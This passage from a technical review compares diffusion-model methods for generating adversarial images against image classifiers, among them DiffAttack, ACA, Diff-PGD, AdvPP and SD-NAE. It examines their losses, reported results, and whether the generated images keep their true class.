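Their measures cover success, fidelity and energy, but none tests whether the images still show the intended class. The wrong class was always the next one in ImageNet's numbering, where adjacent classes are often related animals, so an image can change from one species to another and still look like a good photograph.

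### AdvDiffuser

This account of AdvDiffuser relies on descriptions by Dai and colleagues and in the survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed. According to the survey, AdvDiffuser perturbs the predicted clean image at every denoising step, so the classifier always receives something close to its training images. AdvDiffuser then uses a class activation map, which marks the regions of an image that contribute most to a classifier's score for a class, as a mask. The mask protects the salient regions, usually the main object, so most of the change falls on the rest of the image.

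The mask guards against class drift, a safeguard AdvDiff lacks, but its protection depends on the quality of the map. If a classifier recognises sharks by the open water around them, the map may protect the water while leaving the shark open to alteration.

AdvDiffuser computes the change with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for pixel-bounded attacks, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and brings the image back within a set limit after each one. In standard PGD, the attacker fixes the step size in advance, whereas AdvDiff's shift is proportional to the variance of the sampling step and so shrinks as the picture becomes clean. Dai and colleagues object that adding PGD gradients to diffusion sampling lacks theoretical support, and suggest that AdvDiffuser use AdvDiff's guidance instead.

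Lee and colleagues classify AdvDiffuser as an image-editing method that requires a source image and leave it out of their comparison, whereas *Deceptive Diffusion* treats it as a way to generate new images. The survey reports that AdvDiffuser has success rates of nearly 100% against leading defended classifiers on three datasets, including ImageNet, and an FID two to three times lower than that of an earlier attack.

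### The 2024 comparison on ImageNet

Dai and colleagues compared AdvDiff with DiffAttack and AdvDiffuser on ImageNet in 2024. They used the official code for DiffAttack, which alters the latent of an existing image, and wrote their own version of AdvDiffuser. They gave DiffAttack clean images from the same diffusion model that AdvDiff used. The attacks targeted an undefended ResNet-50, and an attack counted as a success if the classifier chose any label other than the intended class.

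| Method | Attack success rate | FID | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial guidance | not reported | 12.3 | not reported |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 16.2 | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 22.8 | 9.6 |
| AdvDiffuser (reimplemented) | 95.4% | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 20.5 | 28.2 |

AdvDiff had the highest success rate, and its FID worsened the least. Any successful attack should worsen FID somewhat, since the images that a good classifier gets wrong are not typical of their class. The comparison with AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack is uneven because those attacks are untargeted, and Dai and colleagues therefore also tested an untargeted AdvDiff. Its FID was 22.8, worse than DiffAttack's 20.5, so the advantage in image quality belongs to the version that aims for a named wrong class.

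This version transferred poorly. Its images fooled a ResNet-152 20.5% of the time and an Inception-V3 14.9% of the time, against 52.0% and 42.7% for the untargeted version. Dai and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to differences between classifiers' decision boundaries. They also noticed that the Inception score, a quality measure based on an Inception network's class probabilities, depends heavily on whether the attack transfers. FID, another quality measure, uses the internal features of such a network, so an attack that disturbs those features may get a worse FID even if people see no difference.

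The missing success rate in the first row also matters, because ResNet-50 makes some mistakes on generated images without any attack, and the comparison does not separate these from the mistakes that guidance caused. The success rates also do not exclude images whose true class had changed, so the 99.8% measures how reliably AdvDiff changes the classifier's label.

### Later variants

More recent methods also steer during sampling but change the source or form of the guidance. *ScoreAdv* (2025) gradually shifts the sampling distribution towards adversarial images and uses a saliency map to carry over visual information from a reference image. AdvDiff has no such reference for the generated image to stay close to. ScoreAdv's tests covered ten target models.

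An attacker who can only send images to the victim and read its answers has no gradient to use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) takes part of the push from the diffusion model itself. The difference between its noise predictions with and without a competing class $y_{\mathrm{tar}}$ acts as the gradient of an implicit classifier:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{tar}} \mid x_t) \approx -\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \mathbf{c}_{\mathrm{tar}}) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

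where $\mathbf{c}_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is the condition for that class. The attack combines this direction with changes to the latent that it bases on the victim's answers. The direction reflects what the diffusion model has learned about real images of the competing class and contains nothing about the victim's particular weaknesses. It is the same direction that classifier-free guidance follows to draw that class, so a strong push along it carries an obvious risk of class drift.

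In *DiffAdvMAP*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) treat generating adversarial images as sampling from a posterior distribution, the distribution of images given that certain conditions hold. The diffusion model supplies the prior, which favours realistic images. An adversarial constraint requires the image to fool the classifier, and a reconstruction constraint adapts the method to different attack scenarios. They argue that earlier diffusion attacks each suit only specific attack conditions and use the diffusion model mainly as a strong prior. On ImageNet, they report a better trade-off between image quality, flexibility and transfer than the unrestricted attacks they compared it with. A realistic prior alone does not ensure that an image keeps its true class, since a picture of a husky can be as realistic as one of a wolf.

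## Searching for a latent or a prompt that produces an error

AdvDiff perturbs every sampling step. A second family of attacks changes the sampler's input instead, which may be a noisy latent, the pixels of a photograph, or the numbers that represent a word of the prompt. The attacker runs the sampler, gives the finished picture to a surrogate classifier, and computes how to change the input to raise the classifier's error. The attacker then makes that change and runs the sampler again.

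Most of these attacks start from a labelled photograph, so the intended class is the true class at the start. The picture can drift from that class only through changes the search makes to it.

### DiffAttack: turning a photograph into a latent

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack. It uses Stable Diffusion, a publicly available latent diffusion model that generates images from text prompts.

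A result for "DiffAttack" can belong to either of two methods, because a different attack from the same year has the same name. *DiffAttack: Evasion Attacks Against Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) targets classifiers that sit behind a purifier. The purifier adds noise to each input image and removes it with a diffusion model, which should also remove adversarial changes. The attack adds a loss to the intermediate images inside the purifier.

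The photograph-based DiffAttack first needs a latent from which Stable Diffusion would reproduce the photograph. DDIM sampling without fresh noise makes this possible, because each step is then a fixed calculation. A step towards the finished image combines the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$ with the predicted noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

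Inversion uses the same formula to go towards noise:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

An exact reversal would need the noise prediction at $x_{t+1}$, but $x_{t+1}$ is not yet known, so inversion uses the prediction at $x_t$. The error is small if the steps are small.

DiffAttack divides the sampling process into 20 steps and inverts only five of them, which takes the photograph a quarter of the way to pure noise. It then adjusts the resulting latent $x_t$ over 30 iterations. Each iteration runs the five denoising steps, decodes the result into a picture $x'$, computes three losses, and changes the latent to lower their weighted sum.

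### The three losses

The first loss makes the surrogate classifier fail. If $J(x', y)$ is the surrogate's training cost for the correct label $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -J(x', y), \qquad x' = \mathrm{Denoise}\circ\cdots\circ\mathrm{Denoise}(x_t).$$

Its gradient must pass back through the classifier and all five denoising steps. This takes about 14 gigabytes of memory and 30 seconds per image, compared with about 0.3 gigabytes and 0.2 seconds for a simple pixel-bounded attack.

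The second loss uses the diffusion model's cross-attention. For every word of the prompt, Stable Diffusion computes a map of how strongly each region of the image draws on that word. If the prompt is "wolf", the map has high values over the animal and low values elsewhere. DiffAttack sets the prompt $C$ to the name of the photograph's class, averages the maps over the denoising steps, and minimises the variance of the average map $\bar{A}$:

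$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} = \mathrm{Var}\big(\bar{A}(x_t, C)\big).$$

In a map with four regions and values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.0675. When all four values are equal, the variance is zero and the map no longer highlights the wolf. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a diffusion model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures can recognise objects, and that a picture that prevents this recognition should also cause errors in classifiers the attacker can't access.

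The third loss preserves the layout. Self-attention maps record how strongly each region of the image draws on every other region. DiffAttack keeps an unchanged copy of the inverted latent, denoises it alongside the altered one, and penalises differences between their maps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}} = \|S_t - S_t^{\text{fix}}\|_2^2.$$

The total is $10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + 10{,}000\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$. The weights do not show which loss matters most, because the three quantities have different scales.

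The cross-attention loss contributed little to DiffAttack. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, the other classifiers still labelled 66.5% of the attacked pictures correctly without the loss and 65.4% with it. They labelled 74.5% correctly after an attack that changed the pixels directly, without a diffusion model. Most of the improvement therefore came from searching the latent instead of the pixels.

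### How far to invert

The deeper the inversion, the more of the image the search can change. A diffusion model sets the coarse layout of a picture in the early, noisy steps and the fine detail in the later ones. A deep inversion gives a latent close to pure noise, so a change to it passes through many steps and can alter the whole scene. Most of the picture is already fixed when the latent is close to the photograph, and the attack can then change little more than fine detail.

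Chen and colleagues measured the effect on FID, using the ImageNet validation set as the reference:

| Steps inverted (of 20) | Self-attention loss | Tuned reconstruction | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | no | 97.9 |
| 5 | no | no | 66.7 |
| 5 | yes | no | 63.5 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 62.3 |
| unaltered photographs | – | – | 57.8 |

"Tuned reconstruction" means that DiffAttack first adjusts the diffusion model's empty prompt so that the unaltered latent reproduces the photograph well. The unaltered photographs already score 57.8, partly because there are only 1,000 of them. Inverting five steps instead of ten cuts the excess over that baseline from 40.1 to 8.9, and the other two controls together cut it further to 4.5. Inverting fewer steps therefore contributes most to preserving the picture.

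The total number of steps also matters. With five inverted steps out of only ten, the latent was halfway to pure noise, and the structure of the picture changed completely. Chen and colleagues used fewer inversion steps for individual pictures that came out badly distorted.

### What the transfer results measured

Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack in 2023 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the mean accuracy of the other ten classifiers fell from 89.0% on the original photographs to 39.2% on the attacked ones.

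The best pixel-bounded attack in the comparison, S²I-FGSM, could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels and lowered mean accuracy to 40.9%. That is close to the mean under DiffAttack, but the two attacks did well on different models. On the four other convolutional networks, which resemble ResNet-50 in design, mean accuracy was 19.6% under S²I-FGSM and 29.8% under DiffAttack. On the four transformers, which have a different design, it was 60.2% under S²I-FGSM and 46.8% under DiffAttack. DiffAttack's images also had a better FID, 62.6 compared with 79.8 for S²I-FGSM.

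DiffAttack transferred best on average from four of the six surrogates in the main comparison. It lost narrowly with ConvNeXt and clearly with Inception-v3, where two pixel-bounded attacks transferred better. When Inception-v3 was the surrogate, it also still labelled 13.9% of DiffAttack's images correctly, compared with almost none of the images from the pixel-bounded attacks.

When Chen and colleagues removed the structure controls, the attack transferred much better. With a VGG-19 surrogate, mean accuracy on the other models dropped from 38.2% to 25.5%, while FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2. The freer search may have found more weaknesses that the classifiers share, but it may also have destroyed the original object in more of the pictures. A picture whose true class has changed should "transfer" very well, so a high transfer rate is not evidence that the pictures have kept their true class.

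DiffAttack relies on the photograph, the shallow inversion and the self-attention loss to preserve the true class, but none of them strictly limits how much the picture can change. Self-attention maps capture structure and largely ignore appearance, so a wolf and a husky in the same pose could have very similar maps. The cross-attention loss may even work against preserving the true class, because one way to flatten the map for "wolf" is to make the animal look less like a wolf.

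A good part of the attack's transfer to other models comes from changes to the background, which pose less risk to the label. In one trial with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Chen and colleagues allowed changes only on the object, and the other models' mean accuracy rose from 65.4% to between 73.3% and 76.5%, depending on the type of mask. AdvDiffuser's mask instead protects the object.

### ACA: searching from the starting noise

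*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a photograph and searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion. Its method, Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), inverts the photograph all the way to the starting noise. The paper describes natural images as a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrays. The diffusion model represents this surface, and changing the latent moves the image along it, so the attack can change shape, texture and colour together.

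| | DiffAttack | ACA |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling steps | 20 | 50 |
| Steps inverted | 5 | 50 |
| Text prompt | name of the class | automatic caption |
| Limit on each latent value | none | may change by at most 0.1 |
| Search iterations | 30 | 10 |
| Gradient through the denoiser | computed | replaced by a constant |

A full inversion accumulates errors, and classifier-free guidance amplifies them. ACA therefore inverts the photograph without exaggerated guidance and records the latent at every step. It then samples with guidance at Stable Diffusion's default strength. At each step, it separately tunes the embedding of the empty prompt (the list of numbers that represents this text in the model) until sampling reproduces the recorded latents.

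With this embedding and the caption fixed, ACA looks for a change $\delta$ to the starting noise $z_T$ that maximises

$$J(x', y) - 0.1\,\|z'_0 - z_0\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.1,$$

where $z_0$ is the latent of the photograph and $z'_0$ is the latent that the sampler now produces. The penalty in the paper is the mean of the squared differences.

Computing the gradient through 50 denoising steps would need too much memory. Chen, Li and colleagues start from the one-step noising formula, with latents in place of images. If the noise $\varepsilon$ in it stays the same when the noisy latent changes, then

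$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_T} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}} \approx 14.58.$$

This approximation, called the skip gradient, is rough because the predicted noise does depend on the latent, and the true derivative is a large matrix that mixes different parts of the picture. The value 14.58 has no effect on the search, because ACA rescales each gradient to a fixed size, adds it to a running total, and uses only the signs of the total. Any positive constant would give the same result. In effect, ACA computes the gradient at the finished picture and applies its direction to the starting noise. AdvDiff makes a similar correction between its passes.

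With a ResNet-50 surrogate, ACA's pictures fooled nine other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.9% for the best competing method, which recolours photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues also ran the inversion and reconstruction without an attack. The classifiers mislabelled 7.4% of the reconstructed photographs and 6.8% of the originals, so reconstruction alone caused very few of the errors on ACA's pictures.

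The limit of 0.1 keeps the change to the starting noise small compared with the noise's standard deviation of about 1, but 50 denoising steps can turn that small change into a large change in the picture. Chen, Li and colleagues assume that a sufficiently small $\delta$ keeps the content consistent, but they acknowledge that the main subject sometimes changes anyway. They suspect that this happens because the automatic caption describes the photograph poorly.

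This explanation is plausible because the search prompts Stable Diffusion with the caption rather than the dataset's label. If the captioning model described a wolf as "a dog in the snow", the prompt would make a dog more likely throughout the search. Even with a correct caption, the image could still drift, because a prompt only makes some pictures more likely than others.

### Diff-PGD: changing pixels and cleaning them up

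Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, stay closer to the classic attack. Their method, Diff-PGD, changes the photograph's pixels within a fixed limit, as PGD does. Before the picture reaches the classifier, however, it goes through a short clean-up called SDEdit, which adds $K$ steps' worth of noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Each iteration computes

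$$x_0^{i} = \mathrm{SDEdit}(x^{i}, K), \qquad x^{i+1} = \mathcal{P}\big[x^{i} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^{i}} J(x_0^{i}, y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ brings every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its value in the original photograph. In the main experiments, $\epsilon$ was 16/255 and $\eta$ was 2/255. The attack ran for ten iterations, and the clean-up covered three of 50 sampling steps.

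A pixel pattern that the clean-up would remove does not help fool the classifier, so the search favours changes that survive denoising. Xue and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 behind a separate purifier. Ordinary PGD pictures still fooled it 35% of the time, compared with 72% for cleaned Diff-PGD pictures and 88% for uncleaned Diff-PGD pictures. DiffAttack's pictures have also been through a denoiser, and they resist purification as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that a purifier restored 13.9 percentage points of Inception-v3's accuracy on DiffAttack's pictures, compared with 21.5 to 55.5 points on pictures from five pixel-bounded attacks.

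Xue and colleagues also tried replacing the derivative of the clean-up with a constant, much as ACA does for the whole sampling process. The attack kept a high success rate, took half as long and used a quarter of the memory.

Diff-PGD produces two pictures. The uncleaned picture $x^n$ stays within 16/255 of the photograph at every pixel, which gives its label the strongest protection of any picture in this family. That limit is still about nine times the change that fooled GoogLeNet with the panda. The cleaned picture $x_0^n$ looks less noisy and more natural, but the pixel limit does not apply to it, so its label is less protected.

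The diffusion model in the clean-up takes no class label, so it does not steer the image towards the photograph's class. Using only three of the 50 steps makes a change of class unlikely, but a larger $K$ would make it more likely.

In a separate experiment with printed patches, Xue and colleagues removed the pixel limit. They optimised a picture of a cat, printed it and stuck it on a backpack, and the classifier labelled the scene "Yorkshire terrier". The correct label is less obvious than for an altered photograph, since the scene contains both a backpack and a picture of an animal.

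### AdvPP: a product of two densities

DiffAttack, ACA and Diff-PGD each combine a reward for fooling the classifier with something that keeps the picture near the photograph. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, express this combination as a probability distribution. Their attack, AdvPP, aims to draw samples from

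$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}, y_a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_a)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}),$$

where $x_{\text{ori}}$ is the original picture and $y_a$ the wrong class. The victim density $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high where the classifier favours $y_a$. The distance density $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high where the picture resembles the original. If resemblance means a small squared pixel distance, $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a bell curve centred on the original, and the formula describes a traditional attack.

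Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a generative model that has learned which images have the same content as the original. For handwritten digits, they train a model on shifted, rotated and warped copies of a single digit. For ImageNet, they fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model on a single photograph.

In the usual case, the victim density is $p_f(y_a \mid x)^c$, the classifier's probability for the wrong class raised to a power $c$. AdvPP's target is then the same kind of tilted distribution that AdvDiff's gradient steers samples toward, but over images close to one photograph instead of images of a whole class. Like AdvDiff, the diffusion version shifts the mean of every denoising step along the classifier's gradient. It divides the strength $c$ evenly among the $T$ steps and evaluates the classifier on the clean-image estimate. It is therefore a form of guidance rather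 than a search over inputs, though like DiffAttack and ACA it is anchored to a photograph.

Samples from the product may also not fully keep their true class. Zhang and colleagues drew samples from the victim density alone. These showed only indistinct digit shapes for an ordinary digit classifier, but clear digits of the wrong class for an adversarially trained one, which had learned from attacked images. Multiplying such a density by $p_{\text{dis}}$ can produce images with features of both classes, as happened when Zhang and colleagues used the bell curve for $p_{\text{dis}}$.

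To reduce this effect on digits, they chose a victim loss that falls to zero as soon as the wrong class has the highest score, so making the classifier more confident in its error brings no further gain. For ImageNet they returned to the usual loss, which keeps rewarding confidence, reasoning that ImageNet classifiers are less able to generate recognisable objects. On ImageNet, raising $c$ from 5 to 20 increased the success rate on the ResNet-50 surrogate from 84.5% to 91.3%, and the average on other models and defences from 51.6% to 59.6%.

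The anchor in AdvPP is only as reliable as the assumptions behind $p_{\text{dis}}$. Someone has to choose which transformations preserve the content, and that choice can be wrong for particular classes. For example, rotation is harmless for most digits, but a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. With a model fine-tuned on one photograph, nobody explicitly chooses the transformations, so nobody can say in advance which variations the model will treat as the same object.

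### SD-NAE: optimising the word for the class

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, dispense with the photograph. They give Stable Diffusion a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat", keep the starting noise $z$ fixed, and alter only the embedding of the word "cat". If $e$ is the original embedding and $\hat{e}$ the altered one, the search solves

$$\min_{\hat{e}}\; L\big(f(G(z;\,E(\ldots,\hat{e},\ldots))),\, y_a\big) + \lambda\,R(\hat{e}, e).$$

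$E$ is the text encoder, which combines the embeddings of all the words in the prompt, and $G$ is the complete sampler. The loss $L$ falls as the classifier's probability for the wrong class $y_a$ rises, and $R$ penalises the distance between the two embeddings.

The experiment used a small version of Stable Diffusion, ten ImageNet classes and 20 starting noises for each class. ResNet-50 labelled all 200 initial pictures correctly, so every later error came from the search. After up to 20 optimisation steps, 43.5% of the runs had produced a picture that ResNet-50 misclassified but Lin and colleagues still recognised as the requested class. Optimising the encoded prompt as a whole succeeded in 20% of runs, and optimising the starting noise in 10%. The 2018 GAN attack by Song and colleagues, applied to BigGAN, succeeded in 14%.

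Lin and colleagues suggest that the classifier's gradient weakens as it passes back through many denoising steps to the starting noise, and that a change to the whole prompt is partly wasted on words and padding that have little to do with the object. The 10% figure does not show that searching latents works badly in general, because DiffAttack backpropagates through only five steps and ACA does not backpropagate through the denoiser.

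Chen, Chen and colleagues had also tried searching for a text prompt when developing DiffAttack. This search started from the name of the class that the classifier ranked second, which makes drift from the true class more likely from the outset. It fooled the Inception-v3 surrogate about as often as the latent search did, but the other classifiers still labelled 80.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 65.4% for the latent search. The researchers attribute the weak transfer to the text's limited control over local parts of the picture. SD-NAE's results cover only one classifier, so they do not show whether its pictures would transfer better.

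SD-NAE's attack changes the word embedding, which is the only thing that ties the picture to its class. Lin and colleagues recognise that the picture may come to show the class the classifier predicts. The penalty $R$ is meant to prevent this, but they report that its weight $\lambda$ can often be zero, because a few small steps cannot move the embedding far.

Their evidence that a short distance is safe comes from moving embeddings in random directions, where small movements left the content of the pictures unchanged. But the attack moves the embedding in whatever direction raises the probability of the wrong class, and in that direction the picture may start to change class at a much shorter distance.

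A later method, SD-MIAE, also optimises the embeddings of the class label. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) describes this as manipulating "the underlying semantics of the generated image". The method therefore carries the same risk that the image will drift away from its class.

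## What the gradient changes in the picture: hidden noise or visible features of the wrong class

A classifier's gradient can change fine details of a generated picture that people do not notice, or it can add visible features of another class, such as its colours or outline. Ordinary classifiers, trained only on clean photographs, often cause the hidden kind of change. The result is then a bounded adversarial example built on a picture from a diffusion model instead of a camera.

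### Pictures with and without guidance

Collins and colleagues generated pictures with and without AdvDiff's guidance. The two versions looked almost identical, and their difference amounted to a bounded perturbation. Pictures from their own method, NatADiff, differed visibly from the unguided versions. They illustrated the comparison with examples but did not measure the size of the differences.

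Their explanation is that the diffusion model pulls the sample towards natural images while the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the nearest image that the classifier mislabels. Such images lie very close to natural ones, as in the panda example, so the sampler reaches one long before it reaches a picture that really shows the wrong class.

Timing may also matter. In these experiments, NatADiff's classifier gradient started with 70% of the sampling process left, while plain adversarial guidance acted only in the last fifth. By then, the layout of the picture is largely fixed, so even a gradient pointing towards a recognisable husky could change little more than fine detail.

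Collins and colleagues cite two 2024 papers for the claim that an ordinary classifier usually steers diffusion to a coherent picture that gets the desired label without showing the desired class. The stronger support comes from *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024), in which Shen, Jiang and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". In one run the guidance failed, even though the classifier's loss fell to a low level.

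They also looked at the gradients without a diffusion model. Starting from a random background, they took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch". The result resembled the bird when the classifier had been trained on either noisy or attacked images. With the ordinary ResNet-50, the steps produced nothing recognisable.

Shen and colleagues attribute this contrast to smoothness. Suppose that a loss never exceeds $C$. If one averages it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a change $\delta$ to the image can alter the averaged loss by at most

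$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\;\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Training on noisy images has a similar smoothing effect, so tiny changes should matter less. However, the formula is too loose to rule out hidden changes. Changing each of 150,000 pixel values by one brightness level out of 255 gives $\|\delta\|_2 \approx 1.5$, and with $\sigma = 1$ the limit is then $1.2C$, which is too high to exclude anything. The pictures made from accumulated gradients are better evidence than the theorem.

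The other paper, *GradCheck*, only partly supports the claim. Its experiment used small synthetic pictures, each showing one of four sports balls on a white background, and a diffusion model without class input. The table gives the share of 64 guided pictures that the guiding classifier assigned to the target class. "Clean-image estimate" means the classifier received $\hat{x}_0$ instead of the noisy image, and ADAM is an optimisation method that averages and rescales successive gradients.

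| Treatment of the gradient | Ordinary classifier | Noise-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.6% | 96.9% |
| clean-image estimate | 39.1% | 81.3% |
| ADAM | 15.6% | 92.2% |
| both | 85.9% | 78.1% |

Without treatment, the ordinary classifier's gradient produced the desired label no more often than chance, which is 25% with four classes, so the pushes failed rather than adding a hidden perturbation that fools the classifier. Successive pushes were almost at right angles to each other, as random directions in a space of many dimensions would be.

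With both treatments, the same ordinary classifier succeeded on 85.9% of the pictures, and the FID to real pictures of the target ball fell from 126.5 to 24.3. An FID from 64 pictures is rough, but hidden noise could hardly explain a drop of about 100 points, so the guidance must have produced visible features of the target ball. At least in a task this simple, an ordinary classifier's gradient contains usable information about visible content, and the sampler's treatment of the gradient determines how much of that information reaches the picture.

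A defence test on ImageNet gives a more quantitative sign of hidden noise. Collins and colleagues had ResNet-50 average its class probabilities over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each picture, which disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. This cut the success rate of PGD, a pixel-bounded attack, from 99.4% to 14.5%, and that of plain adversarial guidance towards a randomly chosen class from 99.6% to 35.2%. Other classifiers, whose gradients were not used to make the guided pictures, mislabelled between 25.8% and 35.0% of them without any defence. So once the transforms had disrupted the hidden pattern, ResNet-50 did about as badly on these pictures as classifiers that had not been attacked.

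When plain guidance targeted a class similar to the intended one, its success rate fell only from 99.9% to 65.8%. Some of the change it made to the image must therefore have been more than a fragile pixel pattern.

### AdvDiff's similarity scores

Dai and colleagues report two scores for AdvDiff that seem to confirm that the change is hidden. The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which measures the distance between two images in the features of a neural network, is 0.03, where 0 means identical. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, is 0.96, where 1 means identical.

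Both scores compare an image with a second one, and the paper does not state which second image it used. It was most plausibly the picture that the diffusion model produces from the same starting noise without adversarial guidance. Two independently generated mushrooms would hardly reach an SSIM of 0.96, so the second image must have closely resembled the first. If it was the unguided picture, the scores agree with Collins and colleagues' examples.

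Another row of the same table makes this reading less certain. AutoAttack has the worst scores in the comparison, an LPIPS of 0.72 and an SSIM of 0.21, even though it started from clean pictures made by the same diffusion model and could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. With changes that small, the scores should show that the pictures are close to their originals. Either the scores in this row were measured against a different reference or the row contains an error, and AdvDiff's scores are weak evidence until we know which.

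Dai and colleagues also published enlarged views of the changes to a picture of a mushroom. AdvDiff's changes were faint and mostly followed the mushroom's outline. DiffAttack's covered the whole image evenly, and AdvDiffuser's altered the texture. The paper calls AdvDiff's perturbations imperceptible, but one of its captions attributes the attack's success to combining features of the target class with those of the intended class. Both descriptions can be true, but of different pictures. The untargeted version of AdvDiff seems to change pictures more (LPIPS 0.14, SSIM 0.85), and a diffusion-based purifier removed less of its effect. After purification, the untargeted attack still succeeded on 75.2% of pictures, compared with 41.6% for the targeted version.

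### A constructed example with two coordinates

A small calculation shows how the same kind of attack can produce hidden noise with one classifier and class drift with another. Describe each picture of the intended class by two numbers. Visible content $u$ has a standard deviation of 1, and invisible detail $v$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have mean zero and follow independent bell curves. The classifier switches to another label when

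$$a u + b v = 5,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights it gives to visible content and invisible detail. People see another class once $u$ exceeds 3.

The likeliest picture on the boundary minimises $u^2 + (v/0.1)^2$, which gives

$$u = \frac{5a}{a^2 + 0.01b^2}, \qquad v = \frac{0.05\,b}{a^2 + 0.01b^2}.$$

With $a = 1$ throughout, the results for different values of $b$ are:

| Weight $b$ on invisible detail | Visible content $u$ | Invisible detail $v$ | Unguided pictures that get the other label |
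|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.096 | 16% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.0004% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.096 | 0.00005% |

At $b = 50$, the most likely boundary picture looks like an ordinary member of its class because its visible content $u$ has hardly moved. At $b = 2$, it has the same amount of invisible detail, but $u$ is far beyond 3, so people see another class and the classifier's new label may be right. The class people see changes at $b \approx 8.2$, where $u$ equals 3.

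A classifier with $b = 2$ still misclassifies some images that keep their true class, but such images are extremely improbable. At $u = 3$, the invisible detail would have to reach $v = 1$, ten times its standard deviation. Pushing a sampler that far would probably damage the picture and make the "invisible" detail visible to people.

If real classifiers behave like this, drift should increase as they rely less on invisible detail. An attack on a better classifier could then have the same success rate even though more of its pictures really show the wrong class.

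The example leaves out visible features that do not define the class. We can add one as a background coordinate $w$, with a standard deviation of 1, which people ignore when they name the object. If a classifier switches labels at $u + 2v + 2w = 5$, the most likely picture on the boundary has $u = 0.99$, $v = 0.02$ and $w = 1.98$. Its background has changed visibly without changing its true class. Misclassifying a shark on sand is a mistake of this kind, and it requires neither hidden noise nor drift.

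### Robust and non-robust gradients

Several experiments suggest that a classifier's gradient adds more visible features of the target class when the classifier is less sensitive to small changes in the image. One example is the contrast between recognisable and unrecognisable birds in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports a similar effect when existing images are changed to raise the probability of a target class. A robust classifier's gradients left less adversarial noise and produced changes that fitted the class better. In the AdvPP experiments on digits, too, only an adversarially trained classifier produced clear digits of the wrong class.

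What changes in the picture depends on how the gradient is treated as well as on the classifier's robustness. In *GradCheck*, better treatment of the gradient made guidance from an ordinary classifier produce the target ball, without any change to the classifier. With the noise-trained classifier, the same treatment lowered success from 96.9% to 78.1%, and the pictures looked less like the target class. *GradCheck* suggests that the treatment may have smoothed an already useful gradient too much. In later work, Vaeth and colleagues preferred a plain moving average because ADAM's rescaling can amplify differences between steps.

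DPAC offers a more indirect hint, since its gains shrank for stronger classifiers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the gradients of strong classifiers already move the sample among about equally probable images. This would be consistent with the gradients visibly changing one plausible picture into another, but they did not check what the pictures showed.

None of these experiments both varied the victim classifier's robustness and had people count how many adversarial pictures had changed class, so the link between robustness and drift is plausible but unmeasured. Most of the evidence also comes from experiments that tried to generate the target class, whereas an attack adds guidance towards the intended class, which may reduce the drift.

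### How NatADiff works

NatADiff (2025) adds visible features of the wrong class but is designed to stop before the true class changes. Collins and colleagues based it on the observation that natural adversarial examples often contain such features or misleading context. In a photograph that ResNet-50 had labelled "snowplow", the gradient for that class concentrated on a school bus and the snowbanks along the road. In another, labelled "cockroach", it concentrated on a snail and its shadow. These gradients show where changes to the image would most affect the classifier's output, but a step along the gradient might still add only an illegible pattern there.

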